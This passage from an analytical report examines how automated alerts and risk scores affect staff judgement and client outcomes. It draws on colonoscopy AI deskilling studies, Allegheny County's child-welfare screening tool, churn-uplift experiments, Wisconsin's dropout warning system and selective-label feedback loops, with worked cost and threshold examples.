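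| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The share without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In both of the last two rows, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before. Comparing only those rows would show a gain of about 3 points with AI and miss the decline. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed, so the missed growths may have been mostly less dangerous ones, but there were too few advanced adenomas to be sure.

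The study was observational, so something other than the AI could have caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues note that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022. The centres could then take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a heavier workload could have made doctors more tired or given them less time. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest starting rates. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway, which could explain part of the drop.

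*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

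| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but neither group was significantly better or worse after it was removed. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a modest fall, but not one as large as the Polish study's main estimate. But the two studies counted different kinds of growth, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

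The timing of the measurements may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after people stop using the AI. But they also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors may have improved with practice over those years, which could have hidden a loss.

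AI might even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

The evidence that AI causes a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak. A temporary drop in vigilance while people have regular access to AI is more plausible, and it matters more for client management because organisations seldom switch off their alerts.

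### How far these results apply to client work

The people in these experiments watched gauges or examined patients, so applying the results to caseworkers, account managers and care managers is an inference. Alberdi et al. (2009) discuss omission errors with alerting tools that give people non-binding advice, which describes most client alerts as well as mammography software. The absence of an alert could therefore have a similar psychological effect on people who manage clients.

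Relying on flags could be riskier in client work than in mammography in one respect. A mammogram reader looks at every film, marked or not, whereas an account manager may never open the file of a customer rated green. Reminding staff to look carefully will not help if they never open the file. Some missed problems will still come to light without an alert or a routine call, because a customer can complain and a patient can ring a nurse. This is least likely when the client cannot report the problem, like a young child at risk, or does not want to, like a money launderer.

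The Tennessee audit is closer to client management than the experiments are. But it did not compare people who triggered alerts with people who did not, and high caseloads may partly explain why officers skipped routine supervision.

### The case that alerts free time

Supporters of alerts can reply that many unflagged clients received no attention before automated monitoring either. No bank could pay staff to watch millions of accounts by hand, and an alert may be the main reason anyone at GitLab looks at a "Tech Touch" customer, whose score includes no manager's opinion. Automated monitoring takes little personal attention away from such clients.

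A team also finds far more problems per hour by checking flagged clients than by checking clients in rotation. Suppose it can check 575 of the 10,000 clients each month. In the first month, it would find about 6 of the 100 problems by rotation, or 80 by checking the 575 clients flagged at the looser threshold. However, the rotation would reach 6,900 clients in a year, including about 69 per cent of those with a problem that the software cannot detect. A team that worked only on alerts would never find those problems.

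It is less clear whether alerts leave staff with more time for other clients. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid took over part of the monitoring, but students who had it did no better at the joystick task and did not find the work easier. If the manager in the time budget saved 5 per cent of their hours, as Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimated for child-welfare reports, two extra alerts a month would take up the time saved.

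An organisation can reserve some hours for unflagged clients, but this leaves less time for alerts. If the team gave 58 of its 575 monthly checks to unflagged clients and dropped its lowest-ranked alerts, it would miss up to about 4 problems a month that it would otherwise have found. The 58 unprompted checks would find one problem roughly every eight months. When the software works this well, unprompted contact is more useful for checking that it still does than for finding problems. Without such contact, the team has little way of knowing.

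## How staff judge a client once the system has flagged one

A person who reviews an alert can err by following a wrong one (a commission error) or by rejecting a correct one, as when a bank analyst dismisses an alert on a real launderer. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to ignore software's recommendations after seeing that they can be wrong.

Measures that make reviewers less likely to accept false alerts can make them more likely to dismiss correct ones, and vice versa. In the earlier example of 10,000 clients, the looser threshold produced 575 alerts, of which 80 were correct. If a warning about automation bias made reviewers dismiss an extra tenth of all alerts at random, they would drop about 50 false alerts and 8 correct ones. Reviewers improve on the software's alerts only if they reject false alerts at a higher rate than correct ones.

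### Conditions that favour each mistake

In the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people followed software too readily when tasks were complex or time was short. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 paper on a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk score more closely than those of senior workers, who had decided cases before the software arrived. This difference doesn't show which group was right more often. The senior workers also sent more reports for investigation at the same score, so they may have been more cautious.

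Whether people can check an answer may affect whether they trust software too much or too little. Most studies of automation bias involve cockpits or medical diagnosis, where a person could find the correct answer at the time. Algorithm aversion appears mainly in forecasts, such as which students will do well or which defendants will reoffend. Even the best forecast is sometimes wrong, and people rely on software less after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. The two patterns come from separate groups of studies, so other differences between those studies could explain the contrast.

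Staff can check some client alerts against existing facts, while others require a prediction. An analyst can find out whether a large deposit came from a house sale, but a hotline screener cannot look up whether a child will be safe in two years. Screeners may not learn the answer later either. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that before Allegheny County introduced its tool, screeners received no news of what happened to the families they had judged.

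De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias. The effect probably depends on what people have to justify. Having to justify a decision gives staff a reason to check the file, but if they must justify disagreeing with the software, they have a reason to agree with it.

### The fault in Allegheny County's software

A software fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues test whether experienced workers notice wrong scores. The county introduced the first version of the tool in August 2016. Two models, one for removal from home and one for further reports, scored each child on a report from 1 to 20, and the tool showed screeners the highest of these scores. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

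For about the first year and a half, some scores were wrong. Database queries returned zeros for records that existed, so a family's history could drop out of the calculation. Most displayed scores were still right or close.

The researchers calculated what each score should have been and compared workers' decisions with both the displayed and the correct scores. They excluded reports that workers had no choice about, such as those alleging sexual abuse, which left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. If workers had relied only on the displayed score, they would have treated two reports with the same displayed score alike, whether or not it was correct.

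| Cases | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Correct removal score of 18 or more, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct removal score of 18 or more, after the tool | 71% |
| All cases that displayed the mandatory label | 66% |
| Cases that displayed the label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |

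The tool changed which families the county investigated, but the overall share stayed at around 45 per cent. Workers were less likely to follow mistaken scores, even when they needed approval to override them. This counts against a simple account of automation bias, in which people do whatever the software recommends.

Workers noticed understated scores more reliably than overstated ones. When the displayed score was too high, they investigated less often only if it fell in the highest range. Even in that range, they investigated 57 per cent of the mistakenly labelled cases. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway, so the study cannot show how many commission errors the label caused.

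Investigators' later decisions suggest that workers were responding to real need. Among investigations with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case in more than half of those where the score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. Investigators never see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

Workers investigated about the same share of cases with a correct removal score of 18 or more whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This is hard to explain if the displayed label caused the whole rise from 58 to 71 per cent, because cases displayed without it should then have stayed near 58 per cent. Workers may have learned from the tool which kinds of history the county considered serious, or the cases affected by the fault may have differed in other ways.

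The study is also limited because it calls a score "mistaken" only when it differs from what the model should have calculated, and a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about the child. The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because workers could open the records that the software had read as zeros. They could not have corrected an error in the records themselves this way.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers did well partly because they had access to the original data, time to look at it, and training from before the tool existed. The study could not test these explanations separately. If the earlier training was essential, the county's ability to catch errors could decline as new staff replace those who had it.

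Reviewers elsewhere have been better at catching the opposite error. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a Maryland study of sentencing recommendations that were wrong because of human error. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

### How the county's workers decided when to disagree

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine of the county's call screeners and four supervisors. When workers disagreed with the tool, it was usually because of what they knew about the particular case. One high score seemed to rest on the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so workers screened the report out. In another case, they investigated despite a low score because a relative who worried them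 was visiting, which the software could not take into account.

Workers also discounted high scores that they attributed to repeated reports from feuding parents. They could judge the caller's motive from a telephone conversation, while the model counted each earlier report as a sign of risk.

But some overrides rested on guesses about how the tool worked. Workers believed that more people on a report meant a higher score. This was true for parents and alleged perpetrators, but additional children lowered the score. A worker who dismissed a large family's high score as an effect of the number of children would have been correcting for a bias that did not exist.

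Some disagreements arose because screeners wanted to know whether a child was safe now, whereas the tool predicted what would happen over two years. A screener who overrides a correct two-year prediction because nothing threatens the child this week may be applying a different standard rather than making a mistake. The county has to decide which standard it wants before it can count such overrides as errors.

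How often workers overrode the label is also uncertain. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues report in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) that supervisors screened out 21 per cent of the children with the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply a rate of 29 per cent based on the correct scores, or 34 per cent based on the displayed scores. The 21 per cent figure is probably too low because Cheng and colleagues' data appear to have included families with open cases, whom the county investigates automatically.

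### The dispute over racial gaps

Cheng and colleagues found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points under the workers' decisions. It would have been 20 points if the county had relied on the tool alone and investigated every report that scored 15 or more.

In April 2022 the county gave the team a corrected dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work with these results:

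| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The comparison with the tool alone is not quite fair, because at that threshold the tool would have selected about 59 per cent of these children for investigation, while workers investigated about 47 per cent. But the main finding doesn't depend on the threshold. Even if the tool had selected only the children with a mandatory label, about 27 per cent of the total, the corrected data imply a gap of 11.7 points.

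The new data did overturn a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool's decisions agreed with later events for 51 per cent of children and the workers' decisions for 46.5 per cent. In the corrected analysis, the figures were 48.4 and 50.4 per cent, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. The measure is weak because it relies on later removals and reports, and an investigation can affect both.

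Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never intended to do without its workers. They instead used reports from 2010 to 2020 to compare decisions before and after the county adopted the tool. They estimate that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations, which had been about 11 points, by 3.3 points, mainly among high-risk reports. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable.

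These findings can all be true. Workers using the tool produced a smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone, which is a reason to keep people in the process. They may also have produced a smaller gap than workers without the tool, which would be a reason to keep it, but the evidence for this is less certain. Stapleton and colleagues' raw figures show a fall of only 0.7 points, though over a shorter period and without Rittenhouse and colleagues' statistical controls.

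Human discretion can widen such gaps as well as reduce them. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap. However, a gap does not prove unfair treatment, because the groups may face different risks. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a gap of 11 points before the tool was introduced, but only 6 points when they compared reports with the same score.

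The county replaced the first version of the tool in November 2018, so the override figures come from a version it no longer uses. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the tool as still in use in May 2024, and Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote about it in the present tense in July 2026. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter critical of such tools, reports that a federal inquiry into whether the tool discriminates against people with disabilities has been open since 2022 without public findings. This claim needs confirmation from an official source.

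### Explanations, displayed confidence and a first judgement

An explanation of a score can help a reviewer tell which facts the software has already taken into account. If reviewers of the 575 alerts found a document that accounted for the client's behaviour in half of the false alerts but only a tenth of the correct ones, they would have such documents for about 248 false alerts and 8 correct ones. An alert with such a document would therefore have about a 3 per cent chance of being correct, down from 14 per cent, and the reviewer would be right to dismiss it if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alert. But if the score had already used the document, the 14 per cent would already reflect it, and the reviewer would be counting the same evidence twice.

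Allegheny County told its workers little about how the score worked because it feared that they would enter data selectively to get the result they wanted. Workers found ways to learn anyway. Some ran the score without a relative, then added the relative and ran it again. Several told Kawakami and colleagues that they would use the score better if they understood it.

Explanations can also mislead. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which explanations helped Facebook users understand how the site chose their posts but not judge whether it chose correctly. They point out that an explanation could have helped or hindered workers in catching the fault in the county's system. A worker who saw "no previous reports" might have spotted the error, or might have trusted the summary and never opened the records.

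Reviewers who see a confidence score also need to know at what probability they should act. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated three displays for computer-security alerts, using a fixed rule in place of an analyst in each. The rule escalated alerts at a probability of 50 per cent or more when the display showed no confidence, 70 per cent or more when it showed uncorrected confidence, and about 9 per cent or more when it showed corrected probabilities and a recommendation.

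The 70 per cent rule missed more attacks, but the researchers assumed that analysts would respond to confidence figures in this way. The rule treats a needless escalation as more than twice as bad as a missed attack, while the simulation scored a miss as ten times worse than a needless escalation. The design also escalates alerts with probabilities between 45 and 55 per cent as a precaution, but this never changes a decision because they are all already above the 9 per cent cutoff. The simulation is a good reason to show the cutoff beside the probability, since a client with a 9 per cent chance of a problem could easily look safe.

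If reviewers form a judgement before seeing the score, the score might not influence how they read the file. According to Cheng and colleagues, the county's screeners assessed the report and made a recommendation before running the tool. But Kawakami and colleagues, who studied the same office, describe screeners using the score to make their recommendation, so practice may have varied. Supervisors, who made the final decision, received the report and the score together. No study of the county compared judging before seeing the score with judging after, so nobody knows whether judging first helped workers catch wrong scores.

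A field experiment by Grimon and Mills, *Better Together?* (2025), offers stronger evidence on the effect of showing staff a score. Grimon and Mills randomly gave child-protection workers access to a risk score. When workers could see the score, racial gaps in investigations shrank among low-risk children, although only 4 per cent of the children in that system were Black. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the results suggest that the score left workers freer to concentrate on other details of the allegation. The experiment compared a score with no score, so it does not show whether adding an explanation or a confidence figure would have improved decisions further.

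Explaining automation bias to students reduced commission errors in Skitka's flying task, but those students had dependable gauges to check the automation against. Few people who review client alerts have anything as dependable.

### The price of disagreement

Even a reviewer who correctly judges that an alert is false may follow it if disagreeing costs too much. The cost rule for thresholds can be extended to show this. Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the client has the problem, k the effort of overriding the alert, and b the blame the reviewer would suffer if a dismissed client turned out to have the problem. Following the alert costs the same as before, (1 − q) × C_false, but dismissing it now has an expected cost of q × (C_miss + b) + k. The reviewer therefore dismisses the alert only when

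q < (C_false − k) / (C_false + C_miss + b)

The table sets the cost of a false alert at 1 and the cost of a miss at 10.

| Price of disagreement | Reviewer dismisses the alert if the chance of a problem is below |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1% |
| Paperwork worth half a false alert | 4.5% |
| Blame as large as the harm of a miss | 4.8% |
| Both | 2.4% |
| Paperwork worth a whole false alert | never |

A reviewer who faced both the paperwork and the blame would follow the alert even after the document had reduced the chance that it was right to 3 per cent. Dismissing it would be better for the organisation.

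Workers in Allegheny County described two pressures to accept the tool's score. First, overriding the high-risk label required written reasons and a supervisor's approval. The tool's designers wanted this step to make people reflect, but workers found it tedious and sometimes agreed with the score to avoid it. Second, staff knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode the label. Nobody had told them of a limit, but some believed they had exceeded one in certain months. One worker spoke of not wanting to "be accused of not using the tool", and some said they occasionally agreed with a score against their own judgement.

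Supervisors also faced opposing pressure from investigators, who complained about being sent to families for no apparent reason. A supervisor could not easily explain that the score had prompted the visit, because investigators do not see it. These accounts are 13 people's perceptions of the pressure and don't establish how many decisions it changed. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, workers still screened out about a third of the cases that displayed the mandatory label.

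Making it harder to disagree with an alert may be worthwhile if staff would otherwise reject too many correct ones. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps fell most among high-risk reports, where the default was to investigate, and that the gaps varied less between workers after the tool was introduced. Since the county added its low-risk protocol, it has been harder to disagree with low-risk labels as well as high-risk ones, and a low-risk label could discourage a worker from investigating a family that needs it.

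At banks, agreeing with an alert often takes more work than dismissing it. An analyst who dismisses an alert may need to write only a short note, while one who finds the activity suspicious has to prepare a case for a report. This encourages analysts to reject correct alerts, though fear of the regulator pushes them towards reporting. An organisation could even out the effort by asking for an equally brief reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees.

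Written reasons can also help an organisation find where its software goes wrong, but only if somebody uses them. Allegheny County's workers said that when they questioned a score, the replies mostly explained why the score was right. Some workers stopped giving feedback.

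## Whether acting on alerts helps clients, and what the system learns from the results

Staff can judge an alert correctly and still fail to help the client, because the intervention that follows, such as a call, visit or offer, may not work. Most alert systems predict which clients are at risk, but not which clients an intervention would help. Staff who confuse the two can spend their time on people they cannot help.

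### Risk and uplift

Uplift is the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome without it. Suppose a software supplier could know how a call from the account manager would change two customers' chances of staying:

| Customer | Chance of leaving without a call | Chance of staying without a call | Chance of staying with a call | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
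| B | 30% | 70% | 85% | 15 points |

An alert system would rank A first. But calling 100 customers like A would keep 2 who would otherwise have left, compared with 15 for 100 customers like B. Perhaps A has already signed with a competitor, while B has a problem that the manager can fix.

The cost rule for thresholds assumed that a correct alert prevents all the harm. To relax that assumption, let p be the probability that the client has or will develop the problem, s the share of such problems that the intervention prevents, and h the probability that it causes the problem in a client who would otherwise have been fine. Then

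uplift = s × p − h × (1 − p)

Ranking clients by p is sure to give the right order only if s and h are the same for everyone. Here h is zero, but s is 2.5 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B, so ranking by p puts them in the wrong order. If h is large enough, uplift is negative and the organisation should leave the client alone.

A supplier either calls a customer or doesn't, so it can never see both outcomes for that customer. It can reliably estimate the effect of calling, known as uplift, by choosing at random which customers to call and then comparing similar customers in the two groups, a comparison that a record of past cancellations does not contain.

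Uplift matters less when an organisation mainly wants to detect something. For example, a bank doesn't report a suspected money launderer to help that customer, so ranking customers by risk suits its purpose better than ranking them by uplift.

### Experiments on keeping customers

Some interventions drive customers away. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, tested the common tactic of contacting customers to encourage them to switch to a plan that better suits their usage. The randomised experiment covered 65,000 mobile-phone customers in South America, according to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*. Over the next three months, the cancellation rate was 10 per cent among customers the company contacted and 6 per cent among those it left alone.

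Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher found support for two explanations. The offer weakened customers' habit of staying on the same plan, and it made those already likely to leave notice how they had been using the service. Customers with falling or irregular usage, or with large charges for exceeding their allowance, were the most likely to leave. Falling usage is also a common reason for a health score to drop, so a supplier that made this offer to customers with red scores might have chosen the people most likely to react badly. The company lost out when customers left, but a customer who leaves after discovering that they are paying too much may be better off.

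*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) used two other field experiments to compare targeting by risk with targeting by uplift. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal messages, and a mobile operator in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up (American Marketing Association, *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*). Ascarza modelled how customers' responses to each offer varied with what the company already knew about them. Choosing customers by predicted response instead of risk reduced churn (the share of customers who leave) by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, making the offer to the customers most likely to leave increased churn.

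Grewal (2019) makes clear in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* that these figures come from simulations on the experimental data, not from campaigns that tested the methods against each other. The simulations are still informative because the companies had made their offers at random, so the customers each method would have chosen included some who had received the offer and some who had not.

Other studies of uplift have had similar results. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) describes an older case at a mobile operator that was losing 9 per cent of its customers a year. This rate rose to 10 per cent when the operator made a retention offer to everyone, but fell to 7.8 per cent when it used an uplift model to choose 30 per cent of customers for the offer. If these rates are comparable, the offer reduced churn by about 4 points among the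 chosen customers and increased it by about 3 points among the rest.

*Segment Discovery* (2024) describes an online business that had been sending retention messages to customers whose predicted chance of staying fell below a cutoff. An uplift model that chose 6.5 per cent of customers produced a retention rate 2.35 per cent higher than the old method and 3.9 per cent higher than sending no messages. The old method therefore raised retention by about 1.5 per cent compared with sending no messages.

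The gain from the new method is surprisingly large if these figures cover all customers. If 80 per cent would have stayed without a message, raising overall retention by 3.9 per cent would have required an increase of about 48 percentage points among the few who received one. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) also found that some groups of customers reacted badly to retention messages, but it studied a similar business and may not be independent evidence.

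Contacting high-risk customers can reduce churn. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* reports a randomised trial at a large telecommunications company, in which putting likely leavers on a list for a call reduced their churn by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2 per cent. The company had to list about 53 customers to keep one who would otherwise have left. Because it called only likely leavers and some of their friends, the trial doesn't show whether the company would have kept more customers by choosing those whose decision to stay was most likely to depend on a call.

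Whether a supplier should target customers by risk therefore depends on the offer and the customers, and it can find out by testing its own offer. It also needs to consider what each customer is worth. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* ranks customers by the extra profit an intervention would bring after its cost, and reports that in two field experiments, campaigns targeted this way were significantly more profitable than those using competing models.

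### Wisconsin's school dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 pieces of data such as test scores, family income and school size. Schools could log in to see these estimates, and the department advised them to attend first to students labelled high risk.

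*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the predictions for about 215,000 students who received a score in eighth grade, the last year before high school.

| Label | Share of students | Share who graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | about 83% | nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | 11% | just under 70% |

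The system ranked students fairly well, reaching about 80 per cent on the ranking measure that researchers used for the sepsis models. But its scores understated students' chances of graduating on time, more so for white students. Among students whose actual chance was 80 per cent, white students scored around 0.35 and others around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have helped white students before equally at-risk students of other races.

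Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to find out whether the labels helped. A student whose score is just below the cutoff for the high-risk label is almost identical to one just above it, apart from the label, so a sudden change in graduation rates at the cutoff is probably an effect of the label and whatever help it brings. The researchers compared 1,888 students very close to the cutoff, in districts that logged in at least once a year.

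Labelling a student high risk instead of moderate risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12. Labelling a student moderate risk instead of low risk had an estimated effect of 2 points, and that interval also includes zero. The labels may therefore have helped a good deal or not at all. The method also provides little evidence about students far from the cutoff, including those at the greatest risk.

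The labels may have done little because schools did not know what to do with them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* says the department gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. The study therefore cannot show whether the schools' interventions were weak or whether they did not intervene at all.

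Evidence from other states is also mixed. Researchers randomly assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools to use an early-warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year the system had slightly reduced chronic absence but did not affect the other outcomes measured. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023), citing the same trial, also credits early-warning systems with reducing course failure.

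Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as class sizes and local incomes. They used each model to select the 11 per cent of students with the highest predicted risk from a test group of about 40,000. Of the students selected with the full model, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those selected with the school-based model.

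The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters. If tutoring adds 5 points to any student's chance of graduating, it helps a group at 68 per cent as much as one at 61 per cent. School-based targeting also needs less personal data and allows help that can only be given to groups, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told the technology news site The Markup (2023) that targeting schools was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

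The argument depends on tutoring helping both groups about equally. If tutoring instead prevented one in eight failures, it would raise the on-time graduation rate by about 4.9 percentage points in the group chosen by the full model, where 39 per cent fail to graduate on time, and by 4 points in the other group. Choosing students by individual scores would then prevent about 22 per cent more failures. But the students chosen by the school-based model had better attendance and test scores, so they might respond better to help. Only an experiment that recorded what help each student received could settle which group benefits more.

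School-based targeting also overlooks struggling students in good schools. It works in Wisconsin because the state's schools are highly segregated. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming that it would work in places with a different social make-up. A bank or software supplier would have to check whether its clients' problems are similarly concentrated in certain groups before it gave up individual scores.

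### How investigating only flagged clients distorts the records

Organisations often train the next version of the software on the results of past alerts, but those results cover only some clients. A bank learns whether a customer's payments were suspicious only if an analyst looks at them, and analysts look mostly at customers with alerts. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because a label such as "suspicious" or "not suspicious" exists only for people whom an earlier decision selected. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that employers likewise learn how well people work only if they hire them.

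When the bank retrains its model, it must decide how to treat customers nobody examined. If it counts them as innocent, the model learns that similar customers are safe. If it leaves them out, the model learns little about customers unlike those the old system flagged. Either way, the new model tends to flag the same kinds of customer as before. Analysts examine those kinds of customer again, and the problems they find seem to confirm that the model was right.

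This can happen even when staff make no mistakes. A hypothetical organisation has two branches, North and South, each with 1,000 clients. Staff have time for 200 reviews in each round. They divide the reviews between the branches in proportion to the problems found in each in the last round, and choose clients within each branch at random. By chance, North starts with 60 per cent of the recorded problems. The table gives the average share of reviews that then goes to North.

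| Round | Both branches have problems in 5% of clients | North has 6%, South has 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| After 1 round | 60% | 64% |
| After 5 rounds | 60% | 79% |
| After 10 rounds | 60% | 90% |
| After 20 rounds | 60% | 98% |
| North's true share of problems | 50% | 55% |

When the two branches have problems at the same rate, an uneven split of reviews that arose by chance never gets corrected. North gets 120 reviews, which find 6 problems, and South gets 80, which find 4, so the split stays at 60 to 40. When North is slightly worse, its share grows every round because it has more reviews and more problems per review. After 20 rounds, South gets about 3 of the 200 reviews, although it has 50 of the 110 problems.

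Ensign and colleagues proved a similar result for police patrols. In their model, an officer chooses which of two areas to visit, with probability proportional to the crimes recorded in each, and adds any crime found there to the record. If the areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of visits depends on chance and the starting records. If the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the higher rate.

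They also simulated patrols with data from Oakland, California, for two districts with similar estimated levels of drug use. Based on those levels, 56.7 per cent of patrols should have gone to the district with the higher estimate, but eventually all the simulated patrols went there.

Residents' own crime reports reduced the distortion but did not remove it. Complaints and staff referrals serve the same purpose in client management. When TD Bank told branches to stop reporting certain customers, it cut off a source of information that did not depend on its software.

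One remedy is to correct for how often staff look in each place. Ensign and colleagues suggest that if police spend 90 per cent of their time in one area, the software should discard 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there, and only 10 per cent of those found in the other area. In their simulations, the patrols then settled close to the right split. The organisation with two branches could divide the number of problems found at each branch by the number of reviews there, which would give 5 per cent for both when problems are equally common in each. No correction works for clients who have no chance of a review, which is a reason to review some unflagged clients at random.

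These results come from mathematics and simulations that assume police discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. They show that a feedback loop can arise under simple conditions, but don't measure how far any real bank or agency has drifted. A model that uses detailed information about each client might drift less, or in ways that are harder to notice than a lopsided split between two branches.

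### When successful help makes a correct alert look false

Perdomo and colleagues say that a high-risk label should be a "self-negating" prophecy, because it is supposed to bring help that prevents the predicted outcome. But when the help works, the model looks less accurate in the records. Suppose a school flags 100 students, 40 of whom would fail to graduate without help, and tutoring helps 20 of those 40 graduate. The records show 20 failures, so the alerts' precision appears to be 20 per cent instead of 40.

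If the school retrains the model on these records, the model will estimate the risk for similar students at 20 per cent. A school that flags students above 25 per cent would then stop flagging and tutoring them, and their failure rate would return to 40 in 100.

Wisconsin retrained its models every year on the five most recent groups of students whose outcomes it knew. Some of those students had received scores, so any benefit from the labels would have affected the training data. If the labels added only 5 points, the distortion was probably small. It would be much larger in a programme that worked well, and the organisation might abandon that programme because so many of its alerts seemed false.

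An organisation can avoid this by recording which clients received help and what kind. A model can then estimate what a client's risk would be without help, although the estimate is reliable only if some comparable clients did not receive it. Withholding help at random from people in serious danger would be unethical, but an organisation that cannot help everyone could choose at random among clients with similar scores.

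An investigation can also make a wrong alert look right. If a bank counts every filed report as a correct alert, and analysts file reports because they are afraid to dismiss a high score, the bank will treat reports caused by the score as evidence that the model is accurate.

### Harm to wrongly flagged clients

A false alert can harm the client as well as the organisation, and how much harm it does depends on what staff do before they know whether the alert is right. A client may never notice that staff have read their file, but an innocent client whose account is frozen may be unable to pay the rent.

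In the earlier example of 10,000 clients, the looser threshold flagged 575, of whom 495 had no problem. If the organisation froze every flagged account for five days while it investigated, those 495 people would together lose 2,475 days of access to their money. Reviews and freezes should therefore have different thresholds. Under the cost rule, if missing a problem does ten times as much harm as a needless review, a review is worthwhile when the chance of a problem is above 9 per cent. If freezing an innocent client's account does 20 times as much harm as a needless review, a freeze is justified only above 67 per cent. An average alert at the looser threshold has a 14 per cent chance of being correct, which would justify a review but not a freeze.

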